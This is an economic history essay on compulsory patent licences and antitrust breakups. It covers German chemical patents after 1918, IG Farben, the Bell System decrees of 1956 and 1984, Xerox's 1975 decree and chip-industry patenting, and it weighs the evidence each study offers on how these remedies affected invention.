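Drug companies often argue that compulsory licences discourage the inventors who lose control of their patents. Moser and Voena could not test this properly, because they measured American invention. Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, looked instead at what German inventors did at home. They collected 79,591 German chemical patents, with application dates from 1900 to 1930, and compared 101 research fields in which Americans had licensed a German-owned patent with 111 in which they had not. (They count 1,246 licensed patents, many more than the 727 in the earlier study.)

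German inventors applied for about three more patents a year in the licensed fields than the trend in other fields would predict, a 28 percent increase on their earlier average of 10.8. Some of the additional patents were probably of little value. German patent owners had to pay an annual fee that rose from 50 marks to 700 by the fifteenth year, so they had good reason to drop patents they did not need. When Baten and colleagues count only patents kept for at least five years, the increase is 17 percent.

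The companies that lost the most also kept inventing. Americans licensed 551 of Bayer's patents and 308 of BASF's. In the licensed fields, firms whose patents had been licensed applied for 0.42 more patents a year than other German firms, a difference equal to 91 percent of the previous average per firm and field. The increase was largest in fields where there had been little competition. Baten and colleagues conclude that the threat of American competition pushed German firms to invent more, much as Arrow would have expected of a monopolist that loses its protection.

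German patenting may already have been growing slightly faster in the licensed fields before 1918, so part of the 28 percent increase may not be due to the licences. Even if licensing caused none of the increase, the study found no sign that it reduced German invention. But the German companies lost their patents only once, in one foreign market, and kept the German patents that protected them at home. They also resumed patenting in the United States, where German inventors received 32 chemical patents in 1919 and 353 in 1930, more than before the war. They might have behaved very differently if they had expected the government to license every successful invention from then on.

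### IG Farben

By then, the German companies had stopped competing with each other. In 1904, Bayer, BASF and AGFA had formed one cartel and Hoechst, Cassella and Kalle another, and in 1916 the two groups joined. German law let any member leave a cartel, so no company dared to give up its own sales division or brand. They solved this problem by merging in 1925, as Poege (2022) explains in *Competition and Innovation: The Breakup of IG Farben*.

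The new company, IG Farben, was the largest chemical company in the world. It received 5.8 percent of all German patents by German inventors and as much as 16.5 percent in chemistry. In the late 1920s it spent between 8 and 12 percent of its revenue on research. This research remained spread across many sites after the merger. IG Farben had at least 25 laboratories, many of its plants had their own patent offices, and nearly all of its main factories made a broad range of the same chemicals.

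IG Farben made much of the synthetic fuel and rubber that Germany needed for the Second World War. It used slave labour and built one of its most advanced factories at Auschwitz. One of its subsidiaries supplied the pesticide the Nazis used to murder more than a million people there and at other camps.

The Allies confiscated IG Farben in 1945 and then argued about what to do with it. American officials wanted to divide it into many small firms because, as Müller writes in *Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy*, they wanted a democratic German state that domestic business could not control. West German officials and businessmen wanted large companies, and the British and French also preferred sizable ones. By 1950 the Western Allies were more worried about the Soviet Union, and they accepted the German plan almost intact, according to Time's *The Heirs of I. G. Farben*.

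The breakup roughly followed the occupation zones. The main works in the British zone became Bayer, those in the American zone Hoechst, and those in the French zone BASF. There were also about a dozen smaller successors. All three large companies legally existed again by the end of January 1952. Each received the patents on inventions from its own laboratories, plus free licences to the patents that went to the others. Each also kept its factories and much of its staff. According to Bayer's *Corporate History*, the British left Ulrich Haberland in charge of the Bayer works, which he had run since 1943. The successors therefore started with the know-how that Winthrop and Du Pont had lacked.

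### Estimating the effect of the breakup

Poege wanted to know whether invention increased more in technologies where the breakup created new rivals. He calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index from shares of patents instead of sales. Suppose IG Farben had 60 percent of the patents in a technology and three successors would inherit 20 percent each. Its contribution to the index would fall by 2,400 points, from 3,600 (60²) to 1,200 (3 × 20²). If all of IG Farben's inventors in that technology had worked at a single site, the index would not change.

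He calculated this drop for 135 classes of chemical technology from the patents of 1925 to 1939. IG Farben's patents listed the inventors, whose locations usually identified the laboratory and therefore the future successor company. The index would have fallen from 5,910 to 1,582 in indigo-based dyes, but only from 253 to 107 in drug development. He then compared how patenting changed after 1952 in classes with large and small drops. German patents of the period have no usable citations, so he gave more weight to patents whose text resembled later patents but not earlier ones.

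A class whose index fell by 200 points had 77 percent more patenting after the breakup, or about 36 additional patents a year, relative to a class with no change.

This figure is much less well established than the direction of the effect. Poege's formula uses the logarithm of the drop, so it implies that a fall of only 10 points, which would hardly change competition, raised patenting by about 28 percent. The figure also depends on the baseline. Poege measures the increase against 1948 to 1951, when patenting in the affected classes was somewhat depressed. Against the years before the war, his estimates imply an increase of about 44 percent. Companies with no connection to IG Farben had no such slump, and their increase is about 60 percent against either baseline. Poege also tried a measure based only on how evenly IG Farben's work in a technology was spread among its successors, regardless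 of how much it had invested. Patenting rose by about 20 percent for each standard deviation of that measure.

Most of the additional patents belonged to German firms outside IG Farben. Lampe and Moser had found the reverse in the patent pools of the 1930s, where outsiders patented less after competing companies joined forces. Poege studied the records of 355 firms and found that patenting rose among those that worked on the same technologies as IG Farben. Once he accounted for this, whether they sold the same products made little difference. He thinks IG Farben's successors began to invent more and that other firms learned from their work. If IG Farben had mainly been keeping newcomers out of its markets, he argues, firms that already competed with it should not have been the ones to gain.

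After 1952, IG Farben's successors patented more than before, and more than a comparison group based on German electronics companies that the Allies had not broken up. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few successors. They continued to work in the same technology classes, but the texts of their patents grew less alike, so they seem to have specialised more than they duplicated each other's research. The breakup also made firms more willing to patent minor inventions, since average patent quality fell immediately after 1952, though it recovered within a few years.

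There is less evidence on prices. Poege analysed prices and suppliers in his doctoral thesis, *Corporate Innovation* (2021), but left the price results out of his 2022 paper. In *Discussion of "Competition and Innovation"*, Ederer (2021) summarised an early draft as finding that additional suppliers entered and prices fell. He complained that the draft barely discussed the size of these effects. He also asked whether prices had fallen before the additional suppliers entered, which would help to show whether the successors were competing with each other.

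### War and ordinary antitrust

Poege's estimates of the breakup's effect change little when he accounts for other events that might explain the results, namely bombing, the dismantling of factories and the loss of the Soviet zone. The timing also supports his explanation, because the affected classes pulled ahead after 1952, whereas foreign companies' patenting in Germany had jumped as soon as the war ended.

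Poege also assumes that the Allies divided IG Farben for reasons unrelated to innovation. Ederer doubts this, because Allied policy targeted cartels, many of which IG Farben had led. If the Allies had drawn the boundaries where new competition would do the most good, the estimates would be too high. But the boundaries mostly followed the occupation zones, which the Allies had not drawn with chemical research in mind.

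Governments would find both remedies much harder to repeat in peacetime. Neither the Custodian nor the Allies had to prove in court that a company had broken antitrust law, and a defeated enemy could not delay them with years of appeals. The American licensees also learned in an unusually good market, because the blockade had removed their main competitors and tariffs protected them through the 1920s and 1930s. Licensees without that protection might have given up long before the ninth year.

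IG Farben was also easy to divide because it had existed for only 20 years when the Allies confiscated it, and its parts still had their own laboratories, factories and managers. The American telephone breakup of 1984, by contrast, separated a research laboratory from the regional companies that used its inventions. An AI developer that runs its research on one system and one set of chips would have fewer natural boundaries than IG Farben. But it could give every successor a copy of the system, which no chemical company could do with a team of experienced chemists.

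The companies created by the breakup were still large. In 1968, Bayer, Hoechst and BASF together accounted for more than half of West German chemical production, Time reported. They also started with the same owners, because each IG Farben shareholder received shares in all of the successors. Poege thinks this may have weakened competition between them, in which case his estimates are too low. Patenting rose anyway, so breaking up a company may increase invention even if the successors are large.

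## The Bell System: free licences in 1956 and breakup in 1984

Unlike the Allies in Germany, the United States government had to go to court to break up the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, and it needed two attempts. The first case ended in 1956 with free licences to Bell's existing patents but no breakup, and the second led to a breakup that took effect in 1984. Economists have studied both outcomes, so the two remedies can be compared within one industry.

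### A telephone company with a laboratory

According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), Bell's parent company, AT&T, owned or controlled 98 percent of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones in 1956. Its local telephone companies bought all their equipment from another AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric, which therefore made more than 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment. Western Electric based its products on research from Bell Laboratories, the leading industrial laboratory of its day.

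In 1950 Bell Labs had a staff of 6,000, including about 1 percent of all American scientists and engineers. Bell Labs invented the transistor and the solar cell and developed the technology behind cellular telephones. AT&T paid for basic science because nobody could tell in advance which fields would help with telephones. As a result, Bell held many patents it did not need. Federal investigators reported in 1934 that it owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used only 4,225 of them.

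In January 1949, the Justice Department accused AT&T and Western Electric of monopolising telephone equipment through exclusive contracts and refusals to license patents. It wanted the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding and to license its patents at reasonable fees.

Bell had a powerful ally in the Department of Defense. Bell Labs had helped develop the Allies' radar in the Second World War and now ran Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1952 the department helped Bell get the case frozen because of the Korean War. After President Eisenhower took office, his Attorney General asked Bell for concessions it could make "with no real injury". In 1954 Bell offered to license its patents at reasonable fees.

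The consent decree of 24 January 1956 required Bell to license all its existing patents (7,820, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents) free of charge. Bell also had to license later patents to any applicant at a reasonable fee, and it could not enter any business other than telecommunications. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse did not get the free licences because they already had cross-licences with Bell. AT&T kept Western Electric, which remained the exclusive supplier to Bell's telephone companies. For this reason, a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit" in 1959.

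### Who used the free patents

Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. A patent that builds on an earlier one has to cite it, even if the earlier one is free to use. They used Bell patents published before 1949, so the lawsuit could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent. They matched each one to other companies' patents with the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before the suit. The sample had 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 control patents.

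Citations to the two groups moved together from 1949 to 1954. Bell's patents then received more citations from 1955 until about 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Watzinger and colleagues estimate that without the decree, the average Bell patent would have received 0.115 citations a year from other companies. It received 0.135, or 17 percent more. If all 7,820 patents responded equally, the decree produced about 940 additional citations in six years.

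The increase began a year before the decree, but the terms were already known by then. Bell had made its offer in 1954, and *The New York Times* reported on the negotiations in May 1955. In early 1955, Bell's own applications also began to take unusually long to get through the patent office. Bell had good reason to delay them, since it could still charge for any patent issued after the decree.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) confirmed in their article of the same title that innovation increased, but only outside telecommunications. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, repeated the analysis without the transistor patents and again found an increase of about 17 percent, so the transistor alone does not explain the result.

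Newcomers accounted for most of the increase in citations to Bell patents. Watzinger and colleagues classed companies and individual inventors as young and small if they had first applied for a patent less than ten years earlier and had fewer than ten patents before 1949. The decree raised this group's citations to Bell patents by 32 percent. The increase for everyone else was 6 percent, which is not statistically significant. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of a product's sales price, with lower rates for companies that offered their own patents in return. Start-ups had few patents to offer, and the decree spared them from bargaining with the largest company in the world.

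### Fashion, disclosure or invention

Citations are only an indirect sign of invention. Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in citations to Bell patents by General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, or by ITT, which already shared patents with Bell. The decree gave these four companies nothing new, but they should also have cited Bell more if its technology had simply come into fashion in 1955. They made 12 percent of all citations to Bell patents, enough for an increase to show up.

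This test does not rule out a change in what companies were willing to disclose. A manufacturer that used Bell's inventions without a licence had reason not to cite them before the decree but could do so safely afterwards, so citations would have risen even without any new invention. The four companies with existing agreements had nothing to hide, so their behaviour would not have changed. But manufacturers had most to fear from Bell in the telephone business, where citations hardly increased, so greater openness probably explains little of the 17 percent increase.

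Watzinger and colleagues also counted all new patents, whether or not they cited Bell. From 1955 to 1960, technical subclasses that contained one of Bell's free patents had about 25 percent more patent applications from other companies than expected.

That figure depends heavily on how the researchers estimated growth without the decree. Subclasses with a Bell patent had nearly ten applications a year before the decree, while the others had about two. The researchers assumed that, without the decree, both groups would have gained the same number of applications. But applications in the subclasses without Bell patents grew by 24 percent, and if the rest would have grown by the same percentage anyway, the decree added only about 6 percent. The citation results are better evidence because they come from comparing patents that started out alike.

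### Free patents without customers

About 42 percent of the free patents were mainly useful for telephone equipment, the industry the government had sued over. Watzinger and colleagues sorted the citing patents by how closely their technology related to telephone equipment. Almost all the additional citations came from unrelated fields, including measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles.

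Bell still controlled the market for telephone equipment. Its local companies kept buying from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A manufacturer could now copy a Bell telephone without paying for the patents, but most Americans could not have connected it to their telephone line. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was useless without a market to sell in. In other industries, Bell did not compete with the companies that used its patents, and the decree barred it from doing so.

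Telephone technology had not run out of good ideas, since Bell kept patenting in it. But some of the companies best placed to use Bell's patents, such as the large telephone equipment maker ITT, may already have had access to them. The count of all new patents also shows some growth in telecommunications, with 1.4 additional applications a year in each subclass, compared with 2.7 in other fields. So the decree may have helped inventors of telephone equipment a little, but it helped industries unrelated to the lawsuit much more.

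In a 2018 seminar abstract for the Toulouse School of Economics, the researchers stated that compulsory licensing works only if the patent owner cannot shut its rivals out of the product market. This explanation is convincing for Bell, but one company's history is not enough to establish a general rule.

### Teaching rivals to make transistors

Bell began to license the transistor, its most important invention, in 1952, four years before the decree. Bell Labs had made the first transistor in 1947. Transistors switch or amplify electric current, which had previously required vacuum tubes that were bulky and often burned out. Bell offered companies a standard licence for an advance payment of $25,000, which counted towards later royalties. With the antitrust case pending, Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to its market power by charging high prices. Some of its engineers also hoped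 to learn from other companies' improvements.

Bell taught its licensees as well. In April 1952, more than 100 people from about 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on how transistors worked and how to manufacture them, and visited Western Electric's transistor factory. More than 30 companies then took licences. Bell published the material in books that became known as "Ma Bell's cookbook". The engineer Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, took the course. Sony, then a small company struggling to stay in business, applied for a licence in 1953 and used it to make pocket radios.

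Nagler and colleagues found that citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135 percent relative to comparable patents. The 2017 paper had found 52 percent with a broader definition of a transistor patent. Both figures are rough, because no other invention of the time was closely comparable. The control patents include a television apparatus and a method for cleaning strips of metal. Nagler and colleagues therefore also compared how often patents in different fields cited the transistor patents. Citations from outside telecommunications rose sharply after the symposium, while those from telecommunications barely changed.

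The companies that attended the symposia increased their citations by about 600 percent and the others by about 100 percent. Companies with plans for the transistor were the most likely to attend, so part of this difference would have existed without any teaching. About two-thirds of the additional citations came from companies that did not attend, so the patents and the books seem to have been enough for many inventors.

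Even so, Bell probably saved other companies a lot of time by explaining its technology. American licensees of German chemical patents had needed years to work out what the patents omitted. Citations to the transistor patents rose in the year after the symposium.

They did not rise further in 1956, when the decree reduced the royalties to zero. Nagler and colleagues conclude that access mattered more than the royalty rate. But Bell had already cut the rate from 5 percent of sales to 2 percent in 1953, so the lack of a rise in 1956 is weak evidence that a high royalty would have done no harm.

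Several of Bell's researchers left during these years. Gordon Teal joined Texas Instruments, and William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, founded his own company in California. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, believed that the antitrust suit had allowed the American semiconductor industry to get started, and credited both the licences and the departures. In the patent data, nearly all the additional citations came from inventors with no connection to Bell. Nagler and colleagues cannot tell whether, without the licences, these inventions would never have happened or would only have come later.

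### Bell Labs after the decree

Bell Labs kept growing after the decree, from 10,000 employees in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. Bell built on its own patents slightly less, with its citations to them falling by 0.006 per patent a year, less than a third of the increase in citations from other companies. It also patented slightly less in total than it would have if it had kept its earlier share of each field, and it moved its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter.

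But Bell had unusually little to lose. Regulators set its telephone prices so that it could earn a return on its investment, and Western Electric had a guaranteed customer. The decree also let Bell charge nearly the same royalties as before on any later patent. Like the German chemical companies after 1918, it lost its existing patents and kept most of the reward for new ones. Watzinger and colleagues write that it would be surprising if other companies reacted as mildly. Xerox, which had to license its copier patents in the 1970s, is a harder test because it had no regulated income.

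### The breakup

Competitors kept complaining that Bell used its local networks to keep them out, and in 1974 the Justice Department sued again. It accused Bell of refusing to connect competing long-distance companies and other manufacturers' equipment, and of buying mostly from Western Electric. The Department of Defense again pressed for a settlement, but William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, promised to litigate it "to the eyeballs". In January 1982 AT&T agreed to a breakup.

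On 1 January 1984, Bell's local telephone companies became seven independent regional companies. They had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks, and they could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs, but it lost the local networks that all its competitors needed and that it had used to exclude them.

The breakup gave other manufacturers customers, which the free licences had not done. The former Bell companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and only 58 percent in 1986. The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022).

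Watzinger and Schnitzer identified 232 narrow fields of technology in which Bell had received at least five patents in the decade before the lawsuit. They compared these with other fields in the same branches of technology. Patenting by American inventors followed the same trend in both groups until 1982. From then until 1990, it was 19 percent higher in Bell's fields than expected from the comparison, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 percent. The increase was about 1,065 patents a year, or 2.6 percent of all patents granted to American inventors. About half of it came from companies that already held patents in the same branch of technology, so many capable inventors had apparently been waiting for a market.

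The additional patents may have come from companies patenting more of what they invented, especially as the United States created a new appeals court for patent cases in 1982. To check this, Watzinger and Schnitzer looked at research spending. Among companies other than Bell and its successors, research spending in telecommunications rose from about 4 percent of sales to about 6 percent in 1983, and it rose relative to similar industries. This makes it unlikely that a greater tendency to patent explains the whole increase.

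A worldwide boom in telecommunications is a more serious alternative explanation. Digital technology was spreading in the same years, and foreign inventors also took out more American patents in Bell's fields. Watzinger and Schnitzer suggest that foreign companies were responding to the newly open American market, but a boom would have had the same effect. The increase is still 16 percent without software and data patents, so those two areas alone do not explain it. The breakup probably caused a large part of the 19 percent increase, though the timing alone cannot show how much.

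Many people had feared that the breakup would harm Bell Labs. To estimate how much Bell would have patented without it, Watzinger and Schnitzer used a weighted average of patenting at IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched Bell's record before the breakup. Bell's successors together received about 107 fewer patents a year than this average, a fall of 24 percent. IBM makes up almost half of the average, and the government dropped its antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell settlement. If this encouraged IBM to patent more, the true fall at Bell was smaller. Bell's successors also received about 16 more patents a year than the average that ranked among the most cited 10 percent in their field. So the breakup seems mainly to have reduced the number of less important inventions at Bell.

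Inventors also tried a wider variety of approaches. The number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent in a year rose by 7 percent more in Bell's fields than in similar fields. Arrow's theory predicts that a monopolist may neglect an approach that threatens its existing business. A Bell Labs engineer built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T kept it secret because it feared that people would use the telephone less if their calls could be recorded.

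Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar effect after the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil, which had used its control of oil transport against competing refiners. Patenting in oil technologies rose by about 15 percent. Still, in ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), they warn that a breakup can be enormously costly and that governments should use one only if cheaper measures would not achieve the same benefits. Regulators had tried cheaper measures against Bell for more than 60 years, including the free licences of 1956.

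## Xerox: a patent thicket built by one company

Xerox is a better test than Bell of what compulsory licences can do for competition. Free licences did little for makers of telephone equipment because Bell still controlled their customers. Xerox had no such control over the offices that wanted copiers. From 1960 to 1970 it was the only company in the world that made automatic plain-paper copiers, mainly because its patents kept others out.

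### How Xerox got its patents

In 1938 Chester Carlson, a patent attorney, made a barely readable copy with static electricity. His process, later called xerography, puts an electric charge on a light-sensitive surface. Light reflected from the white parts of a page removes the charge, and powder sticks to the areas that are still charged. A copier then transfers the powder to plain paper and fixes it there.

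Carlson assigned his patents to the Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation, and together they tried to interest 36 companies in the invention without success, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *SCM Corporation v. Xerox Corporation* (2d Cir. 1981). A small firm called Haloid, later renamed Xerox, took up the invention in 1947 and bought the basic patents in 1956. Its first automatic plain-paper copier, the 914, reached customers in 1960. By 1970 Xerox's annual revenue had grown from $47 million to $1.7 billion.

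The thicket therefore began with patents that Xerox had bought. Xerox then added patents on improvements from its own laboratories and from research it paid for at Battelle. Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, puts the total at more than 2,000 patents. Conversable Economist's *The Return of the Patent Thicket* (2019) counts 1,700 for photocopiers and notes that Xerox used only some of them in its machines. An unused patent still stops a competitor from selling the design it covers. A rival that defeated one of these patents in court would have faced hundreds more.

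Xerox did license other companies to make copiers that needed specially coated paper. Those machines were cheaper, but the paper cost more, so they suited only customers who made few copies. SCM, a large office-machine maker, got a licence for coated-paper copiers and repeatedly asked for one for plain-paper copiers. In 1969 Xerox's president said, "It's clear that we don't want to license until we have to" (*SCM Corp. v. Xerox Corp.*, District Court in Connecticut, 1978). IBM started selling a plain-paper copier without a licence in 1970, other companies followed, and Xerox sued them all.

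### The 1975 decree

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed an antitrust complaint against Xerox in January 1973. According to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1975), Xerox received about 95 percent of the revenue from plain-paper copiers and their supplies in 1971. The FTC accused it of building a patent structure of "great size, complexity, and obscurity of boundaries" and of trying to replace expired patents with equivalent new ones. It also objected to Xerox's pricing and its insistence on leasing copiers rather than selling them.

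Xerox settled in July 1975 without admitting that it had broken the law. Under the consent decree, almost any company could license any of Xerox's copier patents, American or foreign. The licensee could use three patents of its choice for free. For each further patent, Xerox could charge at most 0.5 percent of the licensee's revenue from the product, up to a total of 1.5 percent. The maximum royalty was therefore the same for a copier that used six Xerox patents as for one that used a thousand. This ceiling let a manufacturer estimate its royalty costs without first working out which patents in the thicket applied to its product.

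The decree also covered patents that Xerox received over the next six years. For five years, Xerox had to give licensees its blueprints, manuals and production methods, and explain them in writing where necessary. American licensees of German chemical patents had received no such help. But a licensee could use this know-how only for manufacturing in the United States, which later mattered to Japanese companies. For ten years, Xerox could not make contracts in the United States that stopped its copier staff from moving to a competitor.

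In return, Xerox could demand licences to its licensees' patents, though these usually took effect only after at least four years. This gave a newcomer time to profit from an improvement before Xerox could use it.

### SCM v. Xerox

SCM also sued Xerox in 1973 for the profits it would have made with a plain-paper licence. The jury heard evidence for 215 days and deliberated for 38. The jurors found that Xerox had unlawfully monopolised the market by 1969 and had cost SCM $37.1 million, which antitrust law would have tripled to $111.3 million.

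But the only patent-related conduct that the jury blamed for SCM's loss was the 1956 purchase from Battelle. SCM had also argued that Xerox, once it had a monopoly, took out patents mainly to block competing products, but the jury found that SCM had not proved this. Xerox settled the FTC's similar charges, so no court ruled on them. The common account that Xerox deliberately used patents to keep out competitors is therefore less certain than it sounds.

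The trial judge, Jon Newman, refused to award damages for Xerox's refusal to license its patents, and the appeals court agreed in 1981. It held that if a company has lawfully acquired a patent, "subsequent conduct permissible under the patent laws" cannot make it liable under antitrust law. Xerox had bought the patents four years before it sold its first automatic plain-paper copier and at least eight years before a separate market for office copiers existed. It had also spent years developing an invention that IBM and others had turned down. The court feared that companies would stop taking such risks if courts could later punish them for being too successful.

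The Second Circuit wrote that a dominant company would break the law if it knowingly bought a patent that gave it monopoly power over its existing market, but that there was ordinarily no limit on the patents it could generate through its own research. Newman had left open the possibility that a court might order licences for the future even where it would not award damages for the past, and the appeals court did not decide this. In 2000 another appeals court ruled that Xerox had no duty to sell or license patented parts, as Xerox's lawyer in that case recounts in Gleklen (2002), *Per Se Legality for Unilateral Refusals to License*. A company in Xerox's position thus had little reason to fear damages for refusing a licence, and the worst likely outcome was having to grant licences later.

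### Why a monopolist pays more for a blocking patent

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained why a monopolist might patent a design it never intends to sell. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and a newcomer could enter the market if it had a certain patent. Each firm would then earn 35 a year. The newcomer earns nothing without the patent, so it will pay up to 35 a year for it. The monopolist would lose 65 a year if the newcomer got the patent, so it will pay up to 65. The monopolist can therefore win the bidding at a little over 35 and leave the patent unused.

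The monopolist outbids the newcomer even if it is no better at research, because competition would lower the industry's total profit, in this case from 100 to 70. Xerox would refuse to license for the same reason. A licensee could pay at most the 35 it would earn, while Xerox would lose 65. Mamrak considers this the most plausible reason for Xerox's refusal.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the argument assumes nobody can sell a patent after winning it. Suppose the newcomer can invent the design for 20 and the monopolist only for 50. The monopolist would do better to let the newcomer invent it and then buy the patent for, say, 45. The newcomer then does the research, but the monopoly survives because both sides gain from the sale. Antitrust law may prevent that sale, however. The Second Circuit's reasoning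 suggests that a dominant company may develop such an invention itself but not buy the patent, which would again give the monopolist a reason to do the research, even if it is bad at it.

### When pre-emption fails

The monopolist's advantage disappears if the invention makes its old product obsolete. Suppose the new product would earn its owner 150 a year and the old one would earn nothing. Both companies would pay up to 150 for the patent, so neither outbids the other.

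Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the newcomer has the stronger incentive if the outcome of research is also uncertain. In an auction, the monopolist knows that the newcomer will get the patent unless outbid. In a research race, both may fail for years, while the monopolist keeps earning 100. In a year when the newcomer would not otherwise succeed, research that raises the chance of success by ten percentage points is worth 15 to the newcomer, which would otherwise earn nothing, but only 5 to the monopolist, which would add 50 to its existing profit. This extends Arrow's argument about a secure monopolist to one with a challenger. The argument is weaker for small improvements, which leave the old product worth defending.

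Pre-emption also fails when there are too many routes into the market. If the monopolist has to outbid newcomers for every route, two are enough to defeat it, since it would pay 35 twice to protect 65. If it starts before anyone else does, it pays only for the research, at 10 a route, and can block six routes for 60. A seventh would raise the total to 70, which is again more than the 65 it is protecting. Xerox had this kind of head start, because it spent a decade working on plain-paper copiers before IBM sold one.

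Now suppose AI cuts the cost of inventing each route from 10 to 1. The monopolist can then block up to 64 routes. But cheaper research should also uncover more routes, and a newcomer needs only one that the monopolist missed. The monopolist can block every workable route if there are 40, but not if there are 100. Cheaper invention also attracts new challengers. A newcomer that expects to earn 35 would not spend 40 on a design, even if no patent stood in its way, but it would spend 4.

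This calculation changes if only the monopolist has the better research system. It could then block 60 routes for a total of 60 instead of 600, while its challengers would still pay 10 for each attempt. Cheaper invention therefore helps the incumbent most when outsiders cannot buy research of the same quality. Patent and legal fees somewhat limit this strategy, although AI might make mass filing cheaper too.

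### Defensive patenting today

Recent evidence suggests that market leaders do use patents differently from other companies. In *Patents to Products* (2020), David Argente and co-authors matched the text of patents to descriptions of consumer goods. Market leaders patented more than their smaller competitors but introduced new products at a lower rate. The leaders' patents were associated with higher sales, even after accounting for the new products those patents led to, and with fewer new products from competitors.

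In *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates found that patenting across the American economy had become more concentrated among the firms that already held the most patents. In their model, slower diffusion of knowledge from leaders to followers explains most of the decline in new and fast-growing firms. Defensive patents may have slowed that diffusion, but the technology may also have become harder to copy. Argente and co-authors provide more direct evidence, though only for consumer goods. Even there, a competitor might launch fewer products because the leader's were better.

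### The decree or the Japanese designs

Between 1972 and 1977, the price of plain-paper copiers fell by more than 30 percent. Xerox's share of net new placements (growth in the number of installed machines) fell from nearly 100 percent to under 20 percent. Mamrak takes these figures from the economist Timothy Bresnahan. Xerox kept its many existing copiers in offices, and the District Court still called it the world leader in 1978.

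The decree cannot explain all of this, because it came more than halfway through the period and IBM had entered five years earlier. Several of the most successful entrants, such as Canon and Ricoh, were Japanese companies that had designed smaller and cheaper machines, while IBM and Kodak had gone after the large customers that Xerox served best.

To isolate the effect of the licences, Mamrak compared patenting in 2,210 narrow fields of technology. For each additional percentage point of a field's patents that Xerox had to license, other companies filed 0.19 more US patent applications a year after 1975. That adds up to about 160 more applications a year, an increase of 1.4 percent. The margin of error only just excludes zero. The fields also cover many products besides copiers, so the percentage increase in copier patents was probably larger.

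Japanese companies filed about three-quarters of the additional applications. American companies' patenting hardly changed, although they could get the same licences and also use Xerox's know-how in their American factories. Japanese companies that built their copiers in Japan got the patents but not the know-how. This is good evidence that the licences alone were not enough, and that the Japanese companies succeeded largely through their own engineering. The companies that gained already had many patents in related technologies. Start-ups, which had gained most from Bell's free patents, did not benefit.

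On the other hand, good designs would have been worth much less in the United States while Xerox was suing everyone who sold a plain-paper copier. Japanese firms with experience in Xerox's technologies also increased their patenting much faster after 1975 than other Japanese firms did, so a general rise in Japanese research does not explain the result. Mamrak's comparison cannot rule out that these firms had already decided to concentrate on small copiers and would have patented more anyway. The most likely explanation is that the decree let many companies enter the market safely and the Japanese designs determined which of them did well. By 1978, SCM, which had sued for the right to make plain-paper copiers, was selling two models made by a Japanese company.

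### Research under compulsory licences

Xerox had more reason to cut its research than Bell or the German chemical companies, because it had to license its new patents at the same low fees as its old ones. Mamrak estimates that Xerox filed 16 to 30 fewer patents a year than a weighted average of similar companies, mainly Siemens. That drop is far smaller than the 160 patents that other companies added. The estimate may also overstate the loss of invention, because Xerox had less reason to patent its inventions when it had to license them so cheaply.

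In *The Economic Effects of Compulsory Patent Licensing* (1977), the economist F. M. Scherer compared many companies under such orders with others of similar size in the same industries. The companies under orders spent no smaller a share of their revenue on research, and if anything a somewhat larger one. But governments tend to impose these orders on companies that have succeeded through research, and such companies might have spent even more without them. American authorities had also been ordering licences since the 1940s. If every large company already expected that it might one day face an order, the comparison would miss part of the effect.

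Scherer had also helped survey companies in the 1950s and found that those under compulsory licences tended to patent less and keep more of their inventions secret. Secrecy was of limited use to Xerox, because a competitor could take a copier apart. But if a company's most valuable invention were a secret research process, a licensing order that covered only patents would help its rivals very little.

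## Semiconductors and smartphones: patent races, lawsuits and licences for standards

Xerox built its patent thicket alone, whereas in semiconductors and smartphones, dozens of companies own patents that the others need, so each can threaten to sue the rest. Companies with the least to offer in a patent trade are the most vulnerable.

### Why chip makers started patenting

In surveys from 1983 and 1994, research managers at American chip companies rated patents among the least effective ways to profit from an invention. Chips went out of date quickly, so companies relied on being first, on secrecy and on skill in design and manufacturing. Yet between 1982 and 1992, the industry's patents per million dollars of research spending rose from about 0.3 to about 0.6, while the figure for American manufacturing as a whole hardly changed. Hall and Ziedonis (2001) investigated why in *The patent paradox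 revisited*, interviewing managers at seven chip companies and analysing the patents of 95 companies from 1979 to 1995.

The managers repeatedly mentioned two sets of lawsuits. Polaroid forced Kodak out of instant cameras in 1986 and won almost $1 billion in damages. At about the same time, Texas Instruments enforced its basic chip patents in court and then raised its royalties. Manufacturers had previously expected to pay overdue royalties at worst if they infringed a patent, but now they feared that a court would shut down a factory. In the early 1980s, an advanced chip factory cost about $100 million and lasted ten years. By the mid-1990s, it cost over $1 billion and lasted little more than five, so a patent owner could do great damage by stopping production even briefly.

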